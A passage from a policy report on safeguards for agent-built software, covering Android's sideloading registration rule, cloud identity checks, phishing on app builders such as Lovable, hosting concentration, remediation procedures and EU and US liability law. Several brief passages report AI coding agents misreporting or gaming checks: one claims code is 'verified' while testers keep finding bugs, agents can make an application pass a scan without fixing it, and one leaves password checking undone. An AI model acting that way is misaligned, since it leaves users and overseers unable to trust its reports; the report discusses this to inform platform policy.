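| **ADB**, a developer's tool for installing apps | No | Impractical for most users |
| **An organisation's own store** | No | Only devices the organisation manages |

A limited account would be enough for the clinic's staff but not for its patients. Google also leaves out developers in countries under sanctions.

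The advanced flow is an override designed to hinder scammers who coach people into allowing unregistered apps. The user turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, and restarts the phone, which cuts off any call or remote connection. After 24 hours, they confirm the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. The delay will stop many scams that rely on panic, but a patient scammer can call back the next day.

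The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but only for apps from seven participating stores, Keverenge (2026) reports in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. These include Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Xiaomi and other phone makers. In January 2027 Google will start applying the rule worldwide, first to apps from the same seven stores and then, over several months, to apps from every source, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*.

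In late 2026, the check doesn't yet cover apps that people download from a scammer's link, one of the most important routes to close. It is too early to know whether the check reduces fraud. Google says registered apps make up more than 99% of Android installs, but this is weak evidence of protection because Google automatically registered 99% of the apps in its own store, and a scam app with a few hundred victims would barely affect a count of installs.

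### The objections from F-Droid and others

F-Droid is a non-profit store for open-source apps, many of them by volunteers. In September 2025, it said Google's registration rule would end the project. F-Droid cannot make these volunteers register with Google, and if it registered their apps itself, it would take over the exclusive right to distribute them. *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree* (Ticong, 2025) reports that an F-Droid board member called the requirement a "choke point".

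Google has since added the advanced flow and published a guide for registering open-source apps. *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) reports that F-Droid was still operating a year after its warning and preparing a completely rewritten version of its app. But the rule won't apply to stores like F-Droid until 2027, so F-Droid's survival until then doesn't disprove the warning. A new user will have to wait a day before installing any app whose author hasn't registered, and many will probably give up.

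The campaign Keep Android Open points out that Google delivers the advanced flow through Play Services, which it can update without changing the operating system. Google could therefore make the flow harder to use or remove it without the user's consent. The campaign goes too far when it says that the rule "irrevocably blocks" people's right to run the software they choose, since the advanced flow currently lets them do so.

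In February 2026 more than 40 organisations signed an open letter against the rule. They objected that Google would act as gatekeeper for stores and websites where it has no business role, according to TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google to reverse*. The signatories, including the Tor Project and the Free Software Foundation, asked Google to drop mandatory registration for apps outside its own store, according to CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google’s planned mandatory developer registration for Android*. The digital rights group EFF adds that Google announced the rule while fighting a court order that it stop punishing developers who use competing stores. Registration would show Google which apps those stores carry and who makes them.

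Google has a reasonable answer on security but a weaker one on anonymity. It tells developers who don't want to identify themselves to use a limited account or rely on the advanced flow. The limited account's cap of fifty devices is plenty for a student project, but not for someone who publishes a privacy tool anonymously because their government would punish them.

### Asking cloud customers who they are

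Android's rule does not cover web applications, so their hosts would have to make the equivalent check. Banks have long had to identify account holders under "know your customer" rules. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for the US government to put a similar duty on companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule with a wider reach. It would have required American cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records of their names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

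The Biden administration left office a year later without finalising the rule. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting but left in place a 2021 order that also supported the identity checks.

The proposal targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers and would have suited agent-built software poorly. If the clinic is in Britain, it would have counted as foreign, and Lovable might have had to identify the manager because Lovable resells an American company's database. The proposal would not have required this check for an American publishing fake bank pages from Ohio.

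Checking the owners of millions of small accounts would be a lot of work, so a host could require proof of identity only when an application is about to ask the public for passwords or card numbers. Anyone could still build an application and show it to a few invited people without being checked. The clinic's manager would prove her identity once, when she added patient logins.

Even then, a criminal could use a stolen identity or pay somebody else to open the account. The check makes each replacement account more expensive, which matters most to people who need hundreds of them. It also burdens honest people who have no suitable documents and leaves the host with a store of passport scans that could be stolen. The login and payment details that Stripe passes to Cloudflare for an agent are easier to check but are weaker proof of who is responsible.

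### Phishing pages on app builders

Phishing is the clearest reason for app builders to want such checks. The email security company Proofpoint reported in August 2025 that it had detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable URLs in email every month since February. Several URLs can lead to the same operation, so the number of operations may be smaller. Lovable removed hundreds of sites belonging to one group in one week. It said that in July it began blocking malicious prompts as users typed them and scanning published projects daily.

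These measures did not end the problem. According to Index.vn, Dor Zvi of Red Access said in May 2026 that he had found many fraudulent sites on Lovable's own domain, including imitations of Bank of America, Costco and FedEx. Lovable replied that it took such reports seriously and was "actively working to obtain what we need to investigate", as quoted in *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data* (Abdullahi, 2026). Three of the four companies complained that Red Access had given them too little information or time to respond. A platform can't remove a page without its address, so researchers who withhold addresses delay its removal.

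These figures don't include the time between a report and a removal, which is the best measure of how well a platform handles phishing. The hundreds of sites Lovable removed in a week may have been online for an hour or a month. With a daily scan, a page published just after one scan could collect passwords for almost 24 hours before the next. Platforms have both times, so they should be able to publish the typical delay easily.

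The platform should suspend an obvious phishing page without notice and hear any appeal afterward, because notice would give the publisher time to move the page and collect more passwords. It should also suspend the publisher's account and keep the records, because the same person may have published other pages.

### When the owner is careless

The owner of a carelessly built application usually wants it to be safe, and its users rely on it. If Lovable suspended the clinic's tool without warning on a Monday morning, the leak would stop, but the staff would not know which patients to expect that day.

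Telling an attentive owner about a flaw may be enough to get it fixed. Moltbook's team secured its database within hours after Wiz reported the flaw. Other owners ignore warnings. At least three people warned Quittr, an app for men who want to stop watching pornography, that it was putting user data at risk, according to 404 Media's *Multiple Hackers Warned Anti-Porn App Quittr About Security Issue for Months*. One explained the flaw to a developer step by step. The owners didn't fix the problems until weeks after 404 Media had contacted them several times. A host, unlike a stranger, can impose consequences on an owner who ignores its warning.

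In November 2026, Lovable's head of security described a plan for published applications with serious privacy problems. Lovable would notify the owner and set a deadline, then suspend the application until the owner fixed the problems. The plan is too new to have results.

The new plan would be a considerable change. According to KIberblick, Lovable's documentation says that users must make sure their applications are secure enough for their purpose. SC Media reports that after an earlier leak from an application it hosted, Lovable again left users to act on its scan results. Under the new plan, the host would eventually take the clinic's tool offline if a serious problem went unfixed. The law may also require a host to act once it knows of certain harms, as a later section explains.

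The workload looks manageable. Crissy Field's classifier flagged about 4,000 Lovable sites as privacy-sensitive. If Lovable notified all their owners, one in ten appealed, and each appeal took half an hour, the appeals would take 200 hours of staff time, or 25 working days for one person. Reviewing every new application would take far longer.

### A fair procedure for the clinic

Suppose a scan on Monday at 9 a.m. suggests that anyone can read the clinic's appointments table, which holds the names, phone numbers and complaints of 412 patients. Lovable should first confirm this by sending the same request a stranger would. It should record the time, the column names and the number of rows, but not keep the patients' details, because a second copy would also need protecting.

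The notice should reach the manager by email and phone as well as in the app builder, where her agent might handle it without her. It should say plainly that strangers can read 412 patients' details, when the exposure began, whether access records show anyone downloading the list, and what Lovable will do next. She can't judge how serious the breach is without those records, and the clinic may have to report it to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it, an EU legal deadline that KIberblick mentions.

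How long she gets to repair the tool should depend on what strangers can reach and whether the platform has already closed it off. The times below are one possible scale:

| What the platform has confirmed | What it does at once | Deadline before suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers can read health records, passwords or identity documents, or can change records | Closes their access to the affected table | 7 days |
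| Strangers can read names and contact details | Notifies the owner | 3 days |
| The data looks private but may be public on purpose | Asks the owner | 14 days |

The most serious case gets a longer deadline than the second because the data is no longer leaking. The owner can use the week to repair the tool properly instead of having the agent rush out a fix that breaks something else.

Restricting access to one table does less damage than suspending the whole application. Lovable's service runs the database, so Lovable could stop strangers from reading appointments but still let them add new ones. Patients could still send a booking, though the form might no longer show which slots are taken, and the receptionist would have to call people to confirm. Staff who log in would still see the day's list.

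This works less well if the faulty rule lets in every logged-in user. The database may then have no reliable way to tell staff from patients, so blocking patients from the table would block staff too. Lovable would need to give the manager another way to see the list, such as a private page in her own account.

She must also be able to publish a repair while the restriction is in force, or the clinic would be stuck like Railway's customers who could not deploy urgent fixes. Before lifting the restriction, Lovable should repeat the stranger's request and then try to read one test patient's appointments from another's account. Passing a scan would not be enough, because an agent can make the application pass without making the table safe.

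If the manager thinks Lovable is wrong, someone who did not make the original decision should answer her within a working day. Apple took about four days to handle complaints under its EU procedure, and a similar delay would leave her without normal bookings for most of a week. A café owner whose public menu the scanner mistook for private data should be able to restore the menu by confirming what the database table contains, without waiting for anyone.

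The manager should be able to download her data even after a full suspension, because she still has patients to treat. A phisher should not be able to, because the data would be other people's passwords. The platform therefore also needs identity checks to establish who owns an application. Zvi said that some of the exposed applications gave him enough access to take over as administrator and remove the other administrators. If an attacker had done this to the clinic's application, Lovable could give the attacker the patient list unless it checked the request against an identity it had verified earlier.

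### When a deadline leaves patients exposed

Suppose that Lovable followed only the plan its security head described, with notice on Monday and a seven-day deadline. At noon that day, somebody posts the address of the clinic's open table on a forum. The list of 412 patients takes seconds to download, so it could be on dozens of computers by evening. The manager repairs the rule on Thursday, well within the deadline, but every patient's details are already public.

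A few more days of exposure can matter even for a table that has been open for months. Data thieves could have been exploiting the flaws in Lovable's applications for at least a year, according to the newspaper Handelsblatt, which KIberblick cites, but the risk rises sharply when attackers can learn what to look for from a study like Crissy Field's. Platforms are also likely to send out notices at that point.

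For health records, Lovable should close strangers' access as soon as it confirms the leak, and notify the manager at the same time. The clinic loses a few hours of online booking if Lovable is wrong, but nobody can get the records back if the leak is real and Lovable waits. The same reasoning would not justify closing the whole application, because the staff's list and the clinic's opening hours were not leaking.

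A person at Lovable should review each emergency closure within a working day and lift it if the evidence doesn't support it. Lovable should also meet the deadlines it sets for customers. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, a flaw in Lovable's own systems left the projects exposed for that long in 2026. That is almost seven times the deadline the clinic would have had.

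## Software that platform controls miss

Lovable can close the clinic's open table because it runs the clinic's database. If the manager's agent had put the same tool on a rented server, nobody would have scanned it or sent her a notice. The case for platform enforcement depends on two assumptions, that most agent-built software passes through a few platforms and that people can't easily avoid those platforms' controls. Hosting data only partly support the first, and the second holds for some publishers but not others.

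### How concentrated hosting is

A few hosts have a large share of new websites but a much smaller share of all websites. *The State of Web Hosting Q2 2026* (Hawkes, 2026) identified the host of about 2 million sites that launched between late March and mid-June. WPBeginner's *Ultimate Web Hosting Statistics and Market Share Report* (2026) gives October figures for all websites, collected by W3Techs, a company that surveys web technology.

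| Host | Share of new sites | Share of all sites |
|---|---|---|
| **Vercel** | 17.7% | 2.1% |
| **Hostinger** | 17.4% | 5.1% |
| **Shopify** | 13.1% | 5.4% |
| **Netlify** | 6.8% | Outside the top 15 |
| **Wix** | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| **Lovable** | 3.1% | Outside the top 15 |

Seven companies (the first five above, plus Namecheap and Squarespace) hosted 70% of the new sites whose host Hawkes could identify. Those sites were only about 55% of launches, so if the seven hosted none of the rest, their share of all launches would be 39%. The 15 largest hosts together have only 43% of all websites.

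These figures count websites of every kind, including shops and blogs made from templates. They also omit many applications built by agents. Lovable reports about a million new projects a week, yet Hawkes found only 61,772 Lovable sites in 12 weeks. Most of the other projects are probably drafts, and some will have addresses the survey never found.

webhosting.today's *95% of New European Sites on Traditional Hosting Launch Without Embedded AI* (2026) describes a study of more than three million new domains, mostly European, in which web frameworks accounted for only 2.6%. Coding agents often use such frameworks, but an application at a free address under lovable.app or vercel.app needs no new domain, so a study like this wouldn't count it.

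A host's share of sites also depends on how "host" is defined. W3Techs' *Web hosting providers market position report* defines it as the company that the site's owner deals with directly, and counts the company that supplies the hardware separately. Amazon has 4.5% of sites by the first measure and 11.1% by the second. A reverse proxy receives visitors' requests and passes them on to the host. Cloudflare does this for 24.7% of sites, according to W3Techs' *World Wide Web Technology Surveys*. No host comes close to that share, but a proxy only handles traffic and can't read a database's access rules.

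Hosting for app builders may be more concentrated than hosting for the web as a whole. Cloudflare's chief executive has said that most vibe-coding platforms either run on its Workers service or prefer to publish there, according to webhosting.today's *Lovable, Bolt and Replit Are Generating Millions of Projects Every Week* (2026). He was speaking to investors and gave no count that outsiders could check.

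### Ways around the platforms

The server prices below come from WPBeginner, and the other costs are rough estimates.

| Route | Cost | Likely users |
|---|---|---|
| **Rented virtual server** | About $5 to $12 a month | Programmers, and people whose agents set one up |
| **Company data centre** | Little extra for a company that already has one | Banks, hospitals and manufacturers |
| **Home machine** | An old computer, electricity and some setup time | Hobbyists |
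| **Less strict host** | Nothing, or a few dollars a month | Owners annoyed by a block, and phishers |
| **Host that ignores complaints, often abroad** | Probably more than ordinary hosting, plus the risk of a police raid | Criminals |
| **Program on the user's own device** | Nothing | Office workers, doctors and researchers |

The company that rents out a virtual server can still switch it off, but it usually doesn't inspect what customers install. Moving an application to a server in another country can put it beyond a national rule. W3Techs finds that only 33% of websites use servers in the United States, though American companies run some of the servers elsewhere.

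Programs that stay on one device don't need a host. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) describes how a doctor can ask a chatbot for blocks of code and run them in an editor on their own computer. If the program accepts no connections, strangers can't query it over the internet as they could query the clinic's open table. But it could still calculate the wrong dose, and no platform would be able to detect the error.

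### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. By late 2026 the best ones are only months behind the leading commercial models, and they can write a booking tool or a fake bank page. The largest need expensive servers, but smaller ones run on a good home computer. People can therefore run a coding agent without an account at an AI company, and no company can see or refuse their prompts. Users can also retrain the model to remove its built-in refusals.

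Ansari considers models that people run on their own hardware a gap in any control that relies on commercial AI providers. He also cites the argument that restricting access to open-weight models without controlling hardware would only move the risk elsewhere.

A phisher who runs an open-weight model at home still needs a server and a web address to reach victims, and the companies that supply those can act whichever model wrote the page. Open-weight models therefore make the host's checks more important for any software with public users.

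### Careless publishers mostly stay

The clinic's manager is unlikely to leave Lovable for a $5 server, though she could. Webhosting.today argues that people like her never compared hosts. They click the button their app builder provides, and older shared hosting can't run their apps without extra configuration.

A request to fix an access rule probably won't drive many site owners to another host, since few moved even when their free host was about to close. When Hostinger shut down its 000webhost service in 2024, the number of sites Hostinger hosted fell from 15.3 million to 8.1 million in a month. Netcraft's *December 2024 Web Server Survey* (2024) reports that only about 114,000 of the lost sites, fewer than 2%, moved to competitors. Many of the others were probably abandoned long before, so the rate would be higher among working businesses.

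### Attackers move, but moving costs them something

Phishers look for low prices and convenience. Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), in *INFERMAL*, studied which domain sellers and web address endings attract them:

| Feature | Associated change in malicious registrations |
|---|---|
| Each dollar off the price | 49% more |
| Free services such as web hosting | 88% more |
| Programs can register domains or open accounts | 401% more |
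| Strict conditions on registration | 63% fewer |

These are statistical associations, so a seller that raised its price by a dollar might not see the full effect. The third row shows that the speed of removal made little difference to where phishers registered. Nosyk and colleagues attribute this to how quickly a page can collect valuable passwords. On services like Cloudflare and Stripe's, through which agents open accounts and buy domains, fast removal may therefore protect some visitors without discouraging the next phisher.

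The closure of Freenom, a domain supplier favoured by phishers, seems to have reduced the number of phishing domains for less than a year. Freenom gave away domains under five country endings, including .tk. By December 2022, when Meta first sued it, it was the source of well over half of new phishing domains under country endings, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2023). After it closed, phishing under its five endings almost disappeared, and the total number of phishing domains dropped in February 2023. By January 2024 phishers seemed to have recovered, according to Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024).

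Many of the phishers had moved to cheap domains elsewhere or to free hosting accounts. Attacks from free accounts rose by 51% in a year to about 455,000, or 24% of all phishing attacks. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) reports that these attacks later fell as phishers used Google's Blogspot less, then grew again at other providers. The list of the five most abused providers has changed a good deal over the six years of Interisle's studies.

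Some attackers stay on well-known hosts rather than move to obscure ones. Trend Micro found fake captcha pages, which imitate the "prove you are human" test, on 52 Vercel sites, 43 Lovable sites and 3 Netlify sites. These platforms offer free accounts and web addresses that people and company email filters tend to trust, and an attacker who moves to a little-known host loses that trust.

The type of address also affects how easily a page can move. If the attacker owns the domain and only the host acts, the attacker can buy hosting elsewhere and keep the same address, as *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) explains. But Vercel controls every address ending in vercel.app, so when it removes a phishing page there, any links to it that the phisher has already emailed stop working.

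Losing a domain can hurt even an operation that returns quickly. In December 2022, police seized 49 domains of services that flood websites with traffic for a fee. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that over half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day, but their new domains had 80% to 90% fewer visitors. Such attacks fell by 20% to 40% worldwide, though for no more than about six weeks. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 had little effect on attacks.

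Some hosts exist to serve customers that others reject. In May 2025, the EU sanctioned one of them, Stark Industries, whose servers Russian state hackers had used. Days earlier, after a news report that sanctions were coming, the owners had begun transferring its network to a new company, and they soon renamed the business THE.Hosting. webhosting.today (2026) describes how researchers matched the two networks by technical traces of the same hardware. The servers stayed online until Dutch investigators seized 800 of them a year after the sanctions. Aeza, a similar host under American sanctions, also began moving its addresses to another company's network in July 2025, according to Silent Push. A scan or an identity check at Vercel would not affect customers of hosts like these.

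### An illustration with 1,000 flawed applications

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 applications each have one serious flaw. If 70% of the applications are on participating platforms, scans find 60% of the flaws there, and owners fix 80% of those found, then owners fix 336 flaws (1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8). Of the other 664, 300 are on other hosts, scans miss 280, and owners leave 84 unfixed.

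| Figure changed | Repairs if it rises by 10 points | Repairs if it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| **Applications on participating platforms (70%)** | 384 | 480 |
| **Flaws that scans find (60%)** | 392 | 560 |
| **Flaws that owners then fix (80%)** | 378 | 420 |

The 300 applications on other hosts are the largest unrepaired group, but moving them all to participating platforms would add only 144 repairs, because scans would miss some flaws and some owners would do nothing. Perfect scans alone would add 224. Detection matters most because its rate is the lowest of the three figures. That rate may also be the most optimistic. If it fell to the 34% that CodeQL achieved on GPT-4o's programs, only 190 applications would get repaired.

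The order changes if owners ignore most notices. If they fixed only 30% of the flaws that scans found, the total would fall to 126, and getting more owners to act would help more than improving the scanner. A platform can partly avoid this problem by blocking strangers' access itself.

The example also gives every application equal weight. Suppose ten of them each hold 100,000 people's records and the rest hold 400 each. Those ten would have 72% of the records, so the number of people protected would depend mainly on whether the ten were among the 336. Platforms should therefore start by checking the applications that hold many records.

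### Harm that full coverage would not catch

Even if every application were on a participating platform, scans would still miss secure code that does the wrong thing, like the online shop's code that gave loyal customers two discounts instead of one. The agent's own assurances don't solve this. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes a medium-complexity database application that Google's AI Studio wrote using Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tool reported after each round that its code was verified, but testers kept finding errors. It took four rounds of testing and repair to reach a version they considered nearly free of bugs. The testers knew what the application was supposed to do, which a hosting company usually doesn't.

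Sometimes the instructions given to an agent cause the security flaw. Deng and colleagues found a project with instructions for the agent to disguise a secret OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed number of places, and then publish it with the code. The agent did so. A scanner that looks for text in the format of a key could easily miss the disguised version, but a person could decode it in minutes. The researchers traced only nine flaws to such instructions, but they could count only cases where the instructions survived in the project's files.

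Some software is harmful because it works as intended, such as a tracker that a man uses to follow his former partner, or a debt collector's tool that texts a borrower's relatives every hour. Harm can also come from several harmless applications used together. Suppose one application identifies the street in a photo, another finds who lives at an address, and a third writes friendly letters. Estate agents, delivery companies and charities could each have a good use for one of them. A stalker's agent could use all three within a minute to find someone and write to them under a false name. If the applications were on three hosts, each host would receive one ordinary request. Even a single host running all three would need to link the requests to the same person to detect the misuse, which would mean monitoring how everyone uses its customers' applications.

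### Whether partial coverage is worth having

The strongest argument for platform controls despite these gaps is that most harm from agent-built software may be accidental. The flaws reported in Deng et al. came mainly from recurring agent failures. In one case, an agent left a note to add password checking later but never did, so the live application let people log in without the right password. The owners of such applications have little reason to avoid a check. A check that works for the clinic protects 412 patients, even though a phisher elsewhere can evade it.

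Nobody seems to have measured what share of the total harm is accidental, and it can't be estimated from Deng and colleagues' sample of open-source projects. An accidental flaw also usually harms people only when an attacker exploits it. If platforms repaired 336 of the 1,000 applications, attackers might turn to the other 664.

Whether attackers would switch to the unrepaired applications depends on what limits them. A criminal who has time to blackmail only 20 businesses can find 20 among the 664 unrepaired applications, so the repairs would change which businesses are harmed but not the number. A script that sends the same request to every application would have tried all 1,000 anyway, so each repair reduces what it can steal. Open tables mostly attract scripted attacks, because one test can cover hundreds of thousands of sites, as UpGuard's scan showed.

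## Who is responsible when a hosted application does harm

If a script copies the clinic's patient list, the script's author is to blame, but the 412 patients will probably never learn who wrote it. They can complain to the clinic, whose manager couldn't read the faulty access rule, or to Lovable, whose agent wrote the rule. Hosts' contracts usually make the customer responsible for such a fault.

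### How cloud contracts divide responsibility

Under shared responsibility, a cloud provider secures its platform and the customer secures whatever runs on it. Amazon calls these security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud. If a hospital rents a server from Amazon, Amazon guards the building, maintains the hardware and keeps other customers out. The hospital installs updates, sets passwords and decides which staff can open patient records.

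This is fair to the hospital because its engineers chose the software and can inspect and change it. But the rule hasn't always protected providers from blame. According to *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, companies as large as Verizon exposed data by misconfiguring Amazon's storage service, and many security specialists partly blamed Amazon's confusing settings.

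Replit has published a table that applies the rule to an app builder. Replit takes responsibility for generating the code, running the servers, encryption, backups and the firewall. The customer is responsible for checking that the code is correct and secure, controlling who can see what, testing the application against attack and complying with privacy law. Replit advises customers to read the code the agent wrote, especially the parts that handle logins and data.

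Replit's justification is that only customers know what "fixed" means for their application. That is a good reason to let the clinic's manager decide whether receptionists may see invoices, but a poor reason to make her check that the database enforces her decision. Replit already splits the work sensibly for an application's ordinary functions. The customer decides what the application should do, and Replit writes the code and provides the means to test it. But the same table leaves access control entirely to the customer.

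### Lovable's dispute of CVE-2025-48757

The best-known argument over this rule concerns the open databases that Matt Palmer found behind Lovable's applications in 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that Lovable disputes the entry on the grounds that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". The "disputed" tag notes the disagreement without settling it, and Intruder still showed the tag in December 2026.

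Lovable can reasonably argue that it was not responsible, because the flaw was in its customers' applications rather than its own systems, and some customers want their data to be public. Base44 defended itself in the same way in 2026, telling Axios that an application anyone can open is no more evidence of a breach than a public web page is. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, adds that the law has traditionally held online services liable for their security, rather than the tools used to make them.

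Unlike a text editor, Lovable writes the website. Its agent wrote the access rules or left them out, and the company chose a design in which visitors' browsers query the database directly. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Albergotti that the odds of doing this correctly "are extremely low".

Lovable also knew about the problem when its customers mostly did not. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, gives this timeline:

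- **21 March 2025:** Palmer emails Lovable about 170 exposed sites. Lovable confirms receipt three days later but sends no further answer.
- **14 April:** another engineer publicly demonstrates the same flaw. Palmer gives Lovable 45 days before he will publish.
- **24 April:** Lovable releases a security scan, which checks whether a table has any access rule but not whether the rule is right.
- **24 May:** Palmer retests Linkable, a paid site that he says a Lovable employee maintains. He can still read other people's records, and he adds one for himself marked "paid" without paying.
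- **29 May:** Palmer publishes the flaw.

The other engineer found the flaw independently of Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit and so had a motive to make Lovable look bad. Lovable also conceded that its security was not yet where it wanted it to be. The Linkable test is the most damaging part of the account, because if Lovable's own employee couldn't secure a site after two months' warning, it makes little sense to expect the clinic's manager to do so.

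Finally, Lovable profits from customers who believe that it takes care of security. In April 2025 it told users that sites built with it were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", while advising a human review for sensitive data. Albergotti considers this contradiction a worse mistake than the flaw. Lovable can also earn money from repairs, since its documentation says that ten fixes at a time are free but further ones use credits that customers pay for.

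Lovable's control, knowledge and profit together make a strong case for holding it responsible when a rule is missing. The case is weaker when a rule is wrong because the customer never explained who should see what. Lovable's objection also applies only to its customers, because the 500 or so people whose email addresses leaked from Linkable had not accepted responsibility for its database.

Replit's position is not much better. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in response to the affair, "We can't expect novice developers to audit low-level security configs," but Replit's own table assigns that job to the customer.

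### What the clinic's manager agreed to

Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026) make the manager "solely responsible" for reviewing whatever the agent produces. She also may not store sensitive categories of data unless her plan or a separate agreement allows it, and these categories presumably include patients' reasons for visiting a physiotherapist. She probably broke the contract as soon as patients began to use the form. Lovable had her request for the form, so it could have warned her about this restriction before its agent built it.

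The terms also cap Lovable's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the manager pays $25 a month, the cap is $300, or 73 cents per patient. On a free plan, it is zero. She must compensate Lovable for claims arising from the sensitive data she stored.

The cap doesn't apply where the law forbids it, and the patients never signed the contract. What they can claim depends on legislation.

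### European law in December 2026

Suppose the clinic is in Ireland. Four EU laws could apply, and they bind different companies:

| Law | Publisher | App builder | Host | App store | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Digital Services Act** | No | If it also hosts | Yes | Yes | Since February 2024 |
| **General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)** | Yes | If it handles personal data | Yes, with fewer duties | For data it handles itself | Since May 2018 |
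| **Cyber Resilience Act** | If it offers a phone or desktop app | For apps under its own name | Seldom | Possibly, as a distributor | Reporting since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 |
| **Product Liability Directive** | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, as the maker of a component | In limited cases | To products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

The Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal material that customers store with it, as long as the host doesn't know about the material or acts quickly after finding out. Hosts must give people a way to report illegal material and must explain removals to the customers affected. Governments can't require hosts to monitor everything. A host that checks voluntarily doesn't lose its protection merely for checking, which avoids the problem Prodigy's screening created in 1995.

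A report gives a host knowledge of illegal content only if it is precise enough for a careful host to recognise that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. Lovable told Axios that Red Access's report in May 2026 contained no web addresses. If so, the report probably didn't make Lovable liable for any particular application.

The exemption covers information that a customer provides. The clinic's manager provided a request and her patients provided their details, but the access rule came from Lovable's agent. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that eBay could lose an earlier version of the exemption by helping sellers present or promote their listings. An app builder whose agent writes the whole application gives its customer much more help than that. An ordinary host therefore has a strong claim to the exemption, while an app builder that hosts its own agent's work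 has a weaker one.

Data protection law puts most of the burden on the clinic, which is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use the patients' data. After a leak, the clinic may have to notify the regulator within 72 hours, and it must tell the patients if the risk to them is high. Lovable, a "processor" that handles the data for the clinic, must inform the clinic without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches, but a year later KIberblick still gave the deadline as 72 hours.

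Processors also have their own security duty, and patients can claim compensation from a processor that breaches it. Lovable could have more obligations if it also counts as a controller. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Russmedia, which runs a Romanian classified advertising site, was a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements, partly because the site's terms let it use the advertisements for its own purposes. Russmedia therefore had to check advertisements for sensitive data before publishing them, and the hosting exemption did not excuse it.

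Lovable's terms also give it a broad licence to use customers' data for its own business, including to train AI models, unless the customer objects. The ruling may not extend that far, because an advertising site publishes its users' material, whereas the clinic's table is supposed to be private. But a company that claims the right to use the data will find it harder to argue that it only stores the data for somebody else.

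The Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for manufacturers of digital products. It generally does not cover stand-alone websites, so the clinic's booking page is probably exempt. But if the manager offers patients a phone app under the clinic's name, the clinic may count as the manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who has a product developed and markets it as their own.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The first warning is due within 24 hours and a full notification within 72, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. From December 2027, manufacturers must also ship products with secure default settings.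 Lovable is much better able to meet this duty than the clinic, but the duty would formally fall on the clinic for an app under the clinic's name.

The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software, even if they weren't careless. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and EU countries must have their own laws in place by that date. The clinic's existing tool falls under the older rules, but a substantial rewrite by the agent after that date could bring it under the new ones.

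Either company could be the manufacturer. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's introductory text treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers. The same text excludes mere source code, so Lovable might argue that it supplied only code, but that would be a weak argument for an application it also runs. The clinic could also qualify because it had the tool made and put its own name on it. A contract can't take away an injured person's rights under the directive, so Lovable's $300 cap would not bind the patients.

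Yet the directive would do little for the 412 patients whose details leaked, who would have to rely on data protection law. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the destruction or corruption of personal files. A breach of privacy or a financial loss is not enough by itself, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. If the tool mixed up two patients' exercise plans, a patient with a newly repaired knee who was injured doing deep squats could claim.

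A separate proposed EU directive on AI liability would have made it easier to sue over other kinds of harm, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October over bringing such rules back. A Green member compared the issue to a phone charger exploding in someone's house, which nobody would call innovative.

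### American immunity and the GoDaddy order

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which overrode the Prodigy ruling, still protects hosts. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a host that unknowingly stores a fake bank page is usually safe from claims over what the page says.

The protection ends where the service itself helped to create the information, "in whole or in part". It is unclear how this applies to code written by an agent. Lovable could argue that the user is the creator, because the agent acts only on request. A victim could reply that the user wrote a two-sentence prompt and the agent wrote all the code. The law's two original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it doesn't cover what generative AI produces, though courts don't have to follow their view.

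A victim might also avoid Section 230 by suing over the product's design. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. Their claim concerned a filter Snap had built to display how fast the user was travelling, rather than anything users had posted. A claim that Lovable's design leaves patient tables open would be similar. The patients would still have to prove that Lovable owed them a duty and that the leak harmed them.

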